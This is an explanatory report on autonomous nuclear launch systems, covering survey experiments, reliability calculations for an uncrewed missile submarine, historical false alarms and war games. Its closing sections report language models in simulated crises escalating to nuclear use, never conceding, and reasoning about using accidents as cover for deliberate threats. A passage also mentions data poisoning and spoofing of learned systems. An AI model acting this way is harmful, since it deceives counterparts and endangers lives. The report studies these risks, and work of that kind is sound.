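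The participants then read a new scenario in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of such an attack. In the human version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the automated version Russia's AI launches by itself if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that the orders are real and, in the automated version, that the system is on. The participants answered the same questions again, plus one about how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake.

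In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 people were randomly assigned to read one of the two versions, about half to each. The human version ended by stressing that Putin would make the final decision, and the automated version ended by stressing that a computer would. This wording might have exaggerated the contrast, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for the second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024. They used the milder wording again with 117 MPs in October 2024. Because there were few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

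Naming nuclear weapons had a clear effect in all three experiments, whoever controlled the launch. In the first, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had a downside for Russia, since they increased support for higher British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

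The extra effect of automation was less consistent:

| Compared with a human-controlled threat, did people ... | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| think Russia more likely to carry it out? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.56 points) |
| become more willing to back down? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| think an accident more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.61 points) |

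In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report a rise of more than 13 points in how likely the public thought nuclear use was. That figure probably comes from the second experiment, because the article describes a sample of over 1,000 people. The effect on backing down was strongest in the first experiment, where 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. In the second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

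The MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. On average, they put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the machine in control. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine controlled the launch, a net change of about ten people in a group of 117. The reported *p*-value was about 0.01, so a gap this large would appear about once in 100 such experiments if automation made no difference. That *p*-value implies a plausible range of very roughly 2 to 16 points for the gap. On a seven-point scale of opposition, the same answers moved by only 0.18 points, from about 2.8 to 3.0, with a *p*-value of about 0.04.

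The second of these results is weak, particularly because Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two versions on three questions, which made it more likely that a difference would appear by chance. The nine-point result is stronger, but another sample of MPs could easily produce a much smaller figure.

### Backing down without believing

According to the theory of tied hands, automating a threat makes people more likely to believe it, and therefore more likely to back down. Only the first experiment, which used the strongest wording, clearly shows both steps. In the second, people believed the automated threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they did not believe the threat more. Even in the first experiment, belief accounted for only about a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

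Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate of the risk when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. A cautious person might then back down to avoid the worst outcome, even if it seemed no more likely. Or the MPs may have thought a frightening new machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

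If the first explanation is right, an automated threat frightens politicians for a different reason from the one Schelling gave. Schelling's driver wins by making a crash certain unless the other driver swerves, whereas the MPs seem to have reacted to not knowing what the machine would do. A state that wanted this effect would not need reliable software, and might not need any software.

The MPs also differed from the public about accidents. They put the chance of mistaken nuclear use at 26.3% with Putin in control and 28.2% with the machine in control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may assume a state would test such a system thoroughly before using it. But a state probably could not test software for recognising a nuclear war under real conditions.

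### From an announced threat to a secret submarine

Which version people read, or read first, was chosen at random, so the experiments are good evidence that the wording itself changed some answers. Some politicians in a nuclear-armed country became less willing to defend an ally, so the temptation to announce automation is real. It is also limited, because most MPs did not change their minds, and Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

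The experiments provide much less evidence about a submarine that can fire by itself. In the story, Putin announces the system and Western intelligence confirms that it is on. This rules out a bluff, which would be hardest to do for software inside a hidden submarine. If a state kept such submarines secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, they could only make retaliation more certain, which the experiments did not measure.

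The threat also has a different purpose. Putin's machine protects a conquest by threatening to answer ordinary missiles and aircraft with nuclear weapons, and people have good reason to doubt that threat. The submarine in Guest's scenario would launch in response to what looked like a nuclear war. Most governments already expect a state to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it can, so automation can do less to make the threat believable. Automation might matter more to an enemy that hoped to destroy every link to the submarines first, but no participant had to consider that possibility.

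Answering a questionnaire is also very different from making the decision. The MPs had no classified briefings, no allies on the telephone and no chance to make a counter-threat, and few of them would help make the decision in a real crisis. An attack on an ally might make some of them braver and others more frightened. A survey can also only measure how likely people think an accident is, not how often a submarine's software would mistake a broken aerial for a sign of war.

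## A worked example: an uncrewed submarine decides whether war has begun

Nobody knows how often such software would make that mistake, but assumed numbers can still show how reliable it would have to be.

Suppose a state keeps an uncrewed submarine at sea with nuclear missiles aboard. The submarine launches them if, on the same day, all its order channels go silent and a learned system reports nuclear explosions. A learned system is trained on examples, here recordings and simulations of explosions, earthquakes and ordinary ocean noise. Every input to the calculation is assumed, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

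### A good detector and a rare war

This example assumes that the chance of a nuclear war starting is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 2.7 in a million on any given day. It also assumes that the trigger works in 99% of real wars and goes off by mistake once in a million days at sea. At that rate, one submarine's trigger would go off by mistake about once in 2,700 years at sea.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a war has really begun once the trigger has gone off:

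P(war | trigger) = P(trigger | war) × P(war) ÷ [P(trigger | war) × P(war) + P(trigger | no war) × P(no war)]

Over a million days, about 2.74 wars would begin, and the submarine would launch in about 2.71 of them. It would also launch about once when there was no war, so about 27% of its launches would be mistakes.

Despite the tiny error rate, a trigger means the odds that war has begun are only 2.7 to one. A trigger is 990,000 times as likely on a day when war starts as on any other day, but the other days outnumber the days when war starts by about 365,000 to one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the odds. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses this odds form of Bayes' rule to show why it is a mistake to conclude from the error rate alone that a trigger almost certainly means war, and calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

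A crisis makes both war and false triggers more likely. Suppose the chance that nuclear war will begin is 1% each day, which would add up to about 12% over the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Suppose the rate of false triggers also rises to 1% a day, because conventional attacks can cut the same radio links and cause explosions at sea. The trigger is now only 99 times as likely on a day when war starts as on a day when it doesn't. Since days without the start of a war outnumber days with one by 99 to one, half of all launches would be false.

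| Situation (all figures assumed) | Chance of nuclear war | False triggers per submarine | Share of triggers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million days | 27% |
| Peacetime, war more likely | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in a million days | 4% |
| Peacetime, war less likely | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million days | 79% |
| Crisis | 1% a day | 1% a day | 50% |
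| Crisis, better detector | 1% a day | 0.1% a day | 9% |

The peacetime result depends heavily on the chance of war, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The false-trigger rate of 1% a day in a crisis is also a guess. It may be too pessimistic, since a good system should be able to tell a torpedo from a hydrogen bomb. But a rate measured in peacetime would almost certainly be too optimistic for a crisis, when the submarine is most likely to need its trigger.

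### Ten submarines for 30 years

Ten submarines at sea for 30 years would spend about 110,000 boat-days on patrol. With one false trigger per million boat-days, the expected number of false launches is 0.11, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.11), or about 10%. The daily risk is far higher in a crisis, when a single submarine would have nearly a 10% chance of firing over ten days, even if the crisis ended peacefully.

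A larger fleet makes more false launches, while the number of real wars it could detect stays the same. Ten submarines would make a false launch about once in 270 years on average, whereas the assumed rate of nuclear war is once in 1,000 years. Even if the fleet deterred every such war, it would launch by mistake more often than it prevented a war.

The 10% figure assumes that the submarines make mistakes independently of one another. If they shared the same software, their mistakes would tend to happen at the same time. The average number of false launches would stay the same, but the chance of any false launch in 30 years would be lower, and several submarines would be more likely to fire at once.

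If the state would accept a 1% chance of a false launch over the 30 years, it would need to hold the rate to about one false trigger per 11 million boat-days, or about one every 3,000 years across the fleet. If every false launch started a nuclear war, the fleet would have to prevent about a third of the assumed wars to break even.

### Why testing cannot prove the number

To show that the submarine met this standard, engineers could send it to sea with the launch mechanism disconnected and count the false triggers. If they saw none in *n* days, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/*n* per day, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the chance of a false trigger on any given day is *p*, the chance of *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

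Testing for a rate of one false trigger per 11 million boat-days would take almost 33 million boat-days without a failure, or roughly 89,000 boat-years. Ten submarines would need about 8,900 years. Britain's continuous patrols since 1969 add up to about 57 boat-years.

Engineers have faced this problem with other machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli listed arming nuclear warheads among the uses of software that worried them.

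Evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The usual method gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need only 69 million, while one who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

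If the proportions were the same as for the cars, the submarine's test would take about 22,000 boat-years with strong prior evidence and about 155,000 with weak evidence. For the cars, strong evidence might come from a simple backup that engineers can check line by line, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A simple backup could also block a submarine's launch, but it would still need a way to determine when a launch was justified.

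A better objection is that a computer could simulate the days. Butler and Finelli concede that tests can be much faster for a system that makes few decisions, and the submarine makes only one a day. If simulating each day took a tenth of a second (another assumed figure), the computer could run 33 million days in about 38 days. However, this would show only that the software rarely fails in the simulator. The result would apply to the ocean only if the simulated days included the odd faults and coincidences that cause false alarms, in realistic proportions, and the designers would probably not think of all of them.

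Tests at sea also measure only one of the two possible errors. Any trigger on a peacetime patrol is a false alarm, so engineers can count false alarms, but they cannot count missed wars because no war occurs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a related problem in self-driving cars, where test logs may record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. It finds that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate a car's reliability, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. The submarine's peacetime log would have a much larger gap, because it would contain no wars and probably few crises.

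### Two sensors that fail together

The assumed rate of one false trigger per million days could come from multiplying the error rates of two sensors, a radio receiver and an explosion detector, that are each wrong on one day in 1,000. But that calculation is wrong if one fault can affect both sensors, as with the telephone lines that failed together in 1961.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use a simple correction for shared faults called the beta-factor model, which appears in a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. It divides each component's failures into those that happen separately and a share, β, that strikes every component at once. For two sensors that each fail with probability *q*, the chance that both fail is then:

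[(1 − β) × *q*]² + β × *q*

If we assume that *q* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 1%, separate failures contribute about 1 in a million and shared failures 10 in a million. The two sensors are therefore wrong together about 11 times as often as they would be if all their failures were independent, even though only 1% of each sensor's failures are shared.

In peacetime, this raises the share of false triggers from 27% to about 80%. The chance of at least one false launch from ten submarines in 30 years rises from about 10% to about 70%. Making each sensor more reliable helps less than it seems to, because shared failures fall only in proportion to *q*, while separate failures fall in proportion to *q*².

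An undersea earthquake might black out a coastal transmitter and send a loud rumble through the water. A power fault aboard the submarine could disable its receiver and corrupt its detector's data. Using two different kinds of sensor helps, but it doesn't remove every shared fault. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

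Writing several versions of the software has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This counts against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal to rely on agreement among different algorithms. Shared faults can also stay hidden for a long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions could be 1,000 times as likely to fail together as independence predicts and still run for 100 years without a joint failure.

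The assumed sensor error rate of one day in 1,000 is also lower than that of the American warning system in 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's blog, reports that the system's computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. Nobody recorded these errors before June 1980.

On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although the officers could also see that satellites and radars showed no attack. The air defence headquarters constantly sent messages to check that its circuits worked, and a faulty 47-cent chip had turned these into false warnings by inserting the digit 2 at random. Three days later it happened again, and the crews went back to their aircraft.

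### Petrov's alarm

The best-known false alarm came from a satellite system that rated its own reliability as very high. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more.

According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites matched. Petrov tried to confirm the launches visually, but the weather was too poor. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50.

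Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. No radar had confirmed the missiles. He did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, or from a single base. He knew that engineers had rushed the satellites into service, and he had spent several weeks removing faults from the main computer. The high rating made him suspicious, because he did not think a rating that high was technically possible in those conditions. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

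Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were designed to detect the heat of rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the autumn equinox this angle let the clouds reflect far more of it. If the other satellites did confirm the alarm, as Chatham House reports, this explanation is harder to accept, unless they had the same poor viewing angle. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the bases from a very different angle.

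It is probably an exaggeration to credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, as popular accounts often do. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision, and any of them might have recognised the mistake. Even if none had, the next step would probably have been the preliminary command that prepared Soviet forces to retaliate. An automatic system that launched on a satellite warning would have had none of those checks.

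Bayes' rule shows how much a fact like the number of missiles can matter. Suppose that only one American first strike in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number is then 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, so seeing it would lower an estimated 50% chance of war to about 2%.

Chatham House accepts that a programmer could put that knowledge into software, but doubts that programmers could anticipate every situation. A rule that ignored attacks of five missiles or fewer would have given the right answer in 1983. But an enemy who knew the rule could have used it to kill the Soviet leaders without setting off the system. Petrov could treat the number of missiles as one clue among several, and nobody outside the bunker could know in advance how much weight he would give it.

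### What a learned system has never seen

Software can fail badly in situations unlike those it was built for or trained on, a weakness known as brittleness. Hruby and Miller explain that a rule-based system fails when no rule covers the situation, and a learned system when its training has not prepared it. A learned system can usually handle more situations, but only if it has enough data.

Nobody has data from a war between nuclear states. Recordings of nuclear tests could train the submarine's detector to recognize a single explosion, but designers would have to simulate the sound of a war in which hundreds of weapons go off while transmitters fail and ships sink. Hruby and Miller add that there is little data on early-warning failures, so designers would have to simulate many of the false alarms too. In both cases, they would be training the software on their own guesses.

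On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive quotes Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, as saying that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. *False alarm, nuclear danger* recounts that a check of the early-warning satellites showed no launches. A learned system trained on simulated attacks might have been especially likely to classify the tape as a real attack, since the tape would closely resemble its training examples of war.

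Conditions at sea can also change after the software is trained. A new class of ship might make unfamiliar sounds, or the navy might change its transmission schedule. A war could begin with cyberattacks and conventional missiles that silence the radio days before any nuclear explosion. The software might then treat the silence as the start of a nuclear war and need only one mistaken detection to fire.

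An enemy could exploit these weaknesses. Hruby and Miller distinguish data poisoning, which corrupts the training examples, from spoofing, which feeds the finished system inputs that cause a mistake. Some spoofed images differ from the originals too slightly for a person to see. A state would rarely want to provoke a launch against itself, but a third party might want to start a war between two others, as with a hijacked bomber. An enemy would more likely use these methods to prevent retaliation. After a real attack, it could broadcast recorded news programmes and false routine messages so that the submarine kept operating as if its country still existed.

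Overconfidence makes all these faults more dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, could accept false data with high confidence, and that there was no known solution. A well-calibrated system would be right about 99 times out of 100 when it reported 99% confidence. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but nobody could do this for a system that recognises nuclear wars, so its reported confidence would not be independent evidence that it was right.

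AI models have become far more capable since Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 and Hruby and Miller in 2021, so a current system should handle many unfamiliar situations better than the systems they had in mind. But greater capability does not supply the missing data. Agahi's main worry in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) is that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Agahi also describes the American use of AI to identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. An isolated submarine would have even less chance to check its information.

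### Rules, models and crews

Horowitz and colleagues expected states to prefer rule-based software for nuclear work. Airliners and nuclear power stations have used such software for decades, and engineers can read its rules to see why it took a particular action. For the submarine, a rule might require seven days without any signal, three separate detections of nuclear explosions and no working civilian broadcasts. A naval officer could understand this rule and challenge it.

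But simple rules can't account for evidence that nobody listed. A strict rule would never allow a launch while one foreign radio station was still playing music. If the rule ignored foreign stations, the submarine might miss a news bulletin explaining that an earthquake had destroyed the transmitter. A learned system could take into account what the station was broadcasting, but its designers would find its decisions harder to predict.

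The strongest argument for a learned system is that it could weigh far more evidence than a crew. Agahi gives several examples from early warning. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to help reject false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor was behaving oddly. Aboard a submarine, it could monitor hundreds of radio stations in many languages, compare a distant rumble with thousands of recorded earthquakes and test its own aerial, without the heat and exhaustion that affected the crew of B-59.

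A good enough system might therefore make fewer mistakes than people. In the peacetime example, reducing false triggers from one in a million days to one in 100 million would cut the share of false launches from 27% to about 0.4%. It would be hard to know that the system had achieved this. Its advantage also depends on evidence reaching it. Agahi's examples mostly concern networks that combine satellites, radars and other sources, whereas a submerged submarine may have only a few sensors and a faint radio signal. If the few signals it receives would look the same in a war and an earthquake, even perfect reasoning could not tell the two apart.

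A better model also doesn't have to control the missiles. It could give a crew its assessment and the innocent explanations it had considered, or help a headquarters that has much more information. People might trust it too much, but they would at least have a chance to object. Podvig's account of June 1980 is a reason not to expect too much from this, since officers with direct evidence of peace still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. He suggests that their checklists should have included an option to say they did not trust the machine.

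### Setting the threshold

Whatever software the submarine uses, somebody has to decide how likely war must be before it fires. If a false launch does harm *F* and failing to retaliate in a real war does harm *M*, firing does less expected harm than waiting only when the probability of war is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a false launch is 100 times as bad as a missed retaliation (an assumed ratio), the submarine should fire only when that probability is above about 99%.

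At the assumed peacetime chance of war, a trigger would indicate war with 99% certainty only if false triggers came no more than once in about 36 million days. In the crisis, once in about 9,900 days would be enough, because war is already much more likely. The submarine would therefore need information about how tense the world was, or it would have to use the stricter peacetime threshold all the time.

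A stricter trigger would miss more real wars. This matters less for a fleet than for a single submarine, because even one submarine in the fleet can do enormous damage if it retaliates. The table shows how the two errors might change in the crisis if ten submarines waited longer and required more evidence.

| Setting (all inputs assumed) | Real wars each submarine answers | False triggers per submarine | Share of triggers that are false | Chance that at least one of ten retaliates |
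|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire the same day | 99% | 1 in 100 days | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Wait a week | 80% | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% | Almost 100% |
| Wait a month, with more checks | 50% | 1 in a million days | 0.02% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that each submarine's chance of missing a war is independent of the others', which is as doubtful as it was for the sensors. If they all ran the same software, an enemy who fooled one might fool all ten. Some would also sink while they waited. Even so, a state with several hidden submarines could make false launches much rarer and keep much of its ability to retaliate.

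*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor to illustrate a similar choice, in which an intelligence analyst can warn a leader now or wait for better evidence. The right moment depends partly on how long the leader needs to respond. An early warning can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely, because the leader can put forces on alert and later stand them down. The submarine has more reason to wait, because a missile launch cannot be undone and a hidden submarine has no need to hurry.

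## Escalation in simulated crises

If an uncrewed submarine makes the rare mistake in the worked example and fires its nuclear missiles in peacetime, whether a war follows depends largely on what the attacked government sees and decides in the next 15 minutes. No government has been in that position. Most of the evidence on how such a crisis might escalate comes from war games, played first by people and more recently by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

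### The quarter of an hour after a mistaken launch

Satellites would show where the missiles came from but not who owned the submarine, so officers would have to infer the owner from its position. Radar might confirm the attack some minutes later, and the likely targets would become clear only with more tracking. Missiles fired at the United States might land about 15 minutes after launch, leaving the president less than ten minutes to choose a response.

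The government that owned the submarine might know even less, because nobody would be aboard to report the launch. If it lacked good warning satellites, it might first hear of the launch from the government under attack. Its leaders would probably deny it at first. The warheads could already be landing by the time they learned the truth and apologised.

If a submarine launched its missiles on its own, its government's apology would be hard to believe, because a government that had started a war on purpose would have good reason to say the same thing. If the apology persuaded the enemy to hold fire for ten minutes, a second wave of missiles could destroy more of the enemy's forces on the ground. If the state had kept its launch software secret, the enemy would first hear of it as an excuse. The state might instead have boasted about the software, but even then the enemy might suspect that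 the state's leaders had ordered the attack and were blaming the machine. The leaders also couldn't promise that the attack was over, since their other submarines would probably be running the same software and might not receive an order to stand down in time.

The first missiles would also produce real nuclear explosions that the other submarines could detect. If the attacked state then hit the headquarters and transmitters, the channels that carry orders would go silent too. The other submarines' software would then correctly determine that a nuclear war had begun, and the submarines would fire.

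### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation

The mistaken launch is an example of accidental escalation, in which a fault, a mistake or an unauthorised act makes a conflict worse without any leader choosing it.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to react so strongly. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird 2020) describes a case set in the Baltic around 2030. NATO, fighting to drive out an invading Russian force, uses swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still could.

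A third party could also cause catalytic escalation by firing one missile at the United States from a submarine in waters where Russian submarines patrol, in the hope that American leaders would blame Russia. If Russia had submarines that could launch by themselves, its denial would be less convincing, since Russian leaders couldn't be sure that one of their own submarines hadn't fired.

### What could stop the chain

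A mistaken launch is least likely to escalate if it involves only one warhead. One warhead could not disarm a large nuclear state, so the attacked government might doubt, as Petrov did, that it was a first strike. But software built to retaliate after its country had been destroyed would probably launch more than one. If a submarine carried 16 missiles with four warheads each (assumed numbers), a mistaken launch could send 64 warheads, which would look much more like the start of a war. Even a single warhead might look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders if it were aimed at the capital.

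Over a hotline, the leaders could apologise and say how many missiles the submarine had fired and where they were heading, which the enemy could compare with its radar tracks. They could also take steps that an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as grounding their bombers or revealing where their other submarines were. Few governments could agree on such steps in ten minutes. A slow weapon like the Poseidon torpedo would leave time for them, though there might be no way to stop it.

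The attacked leader could also wait, and retaliate the next day if the apology turned out to be a lie. Waiting is hardest for a state that doubts enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. A mistaken launch would therefore be most dangerous between two such states, which are also the most likely to find autonomous launch attractive.

### Machines and misunderstood signals in RAND's game

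Restraint helps to end a crisis only if the other side recognises it. The American think tank RAND ran a war game to explore how machines might affect signals of restraint, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes the setting in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The conflict involved only conventional weapons.

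The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published a move-by-move account of a simulated crisis. In the simulation, Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched at first, but its AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

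China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

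RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird, one of the report's contributors, warns that if an enemy slowed its attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might attack harder, and both sides could lose their best chance to stop.

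In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans had time to be puzzled by the blockade, and sinking the crewed submarine was a deliberate choice. The players also acted as if they could destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. An enemy might likewise sink an uncrewed missile submarine more readily than one with 130 people aboard.

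One game cannot show how often any of this would happen. The foundation notes that the results depend on the participants, and different players might have ignored the blockade or stopped after the cargo ship. The autonomous systems were also imaginary, so the game tested people's ideas about machines, not the machines. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another American think tank, reports on a more controlled series of games held in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the designers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

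### Teams that could cut off the enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger experiment on what people do when nuclear command is vulnerable. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and most had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

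Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. The remaining teams were in both situations or neither. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario but did not play against an opponent.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used the cyber weapon, scenario 1 | Used the cyber weapon, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
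|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to it | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | Not offered | Not offered | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not offered | Not offered | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. One player who pushed for nuclear use as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached". Teams whose command was vulnerable did not rush to use their weapons before losing them. Many of their members said this vulnerability had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their weapons would work.

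The cyber weapon was more dangerous because it made teams confident. Many saw it as less escalatory than an air strike and hoped that nobody would trace it. It was so attractive that just over 30% of the teams that didn't have the weapon still included it in their plans for the second scenario. Of the 43 teams that described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces in that scenario, 39 included a cyber attack, and 19 of them combined it with other kinds of attack.

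Vulnerability was dangerous in the game because many teams responded to it by delegating launch authority in advance or automating it. One team told junior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, "including submarines", could launch automatically if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if the country was losing the war. Players who feared losing control of their weapons came up with autonomous submarines within about three hours, without any suggestion from the game's designers.

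In a real crisis, one state might cut its enemy's nuclear command links because it thought this was a quiet way to prevent a nuclear attack. The loss of contact would bring the enemy's automated submarines closer to firing.

Because teams were assigned to groups at random, the differences between the groups are better evidence than the result of a single game. But if the 115 teams were split about evenly among the groups, the 21% of one group that used nuclear weapons was only about six teams. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be. The teams had no opponent to answer their moves, so they never had to find out whether the attack had worked or how the other side would interpret it.

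### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had several models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now far out of date, and the results are useful mainly because they prompted better experiments.

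In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

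At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The only game without nuclear use appears to have been GPT-5.2's match against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model acted as a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself.

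| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models also rarely backed down. Payne offered them eight ways to make concessions, and none ever chose one, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

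Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack on the final turn. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed.

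### An accident that only one side knew about

Payne's game also included a rough equivalent of a mistaken launch. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The model that made the move was told that this was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the result. At those rates, a model that took ten nuclear-level actions would have a 40% to 80% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

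The opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate moves, and some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, and Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness it had gained from one. This behaviour supports the attacked government's reason for doubting an apology, since a state can exploit even an accidental launch.

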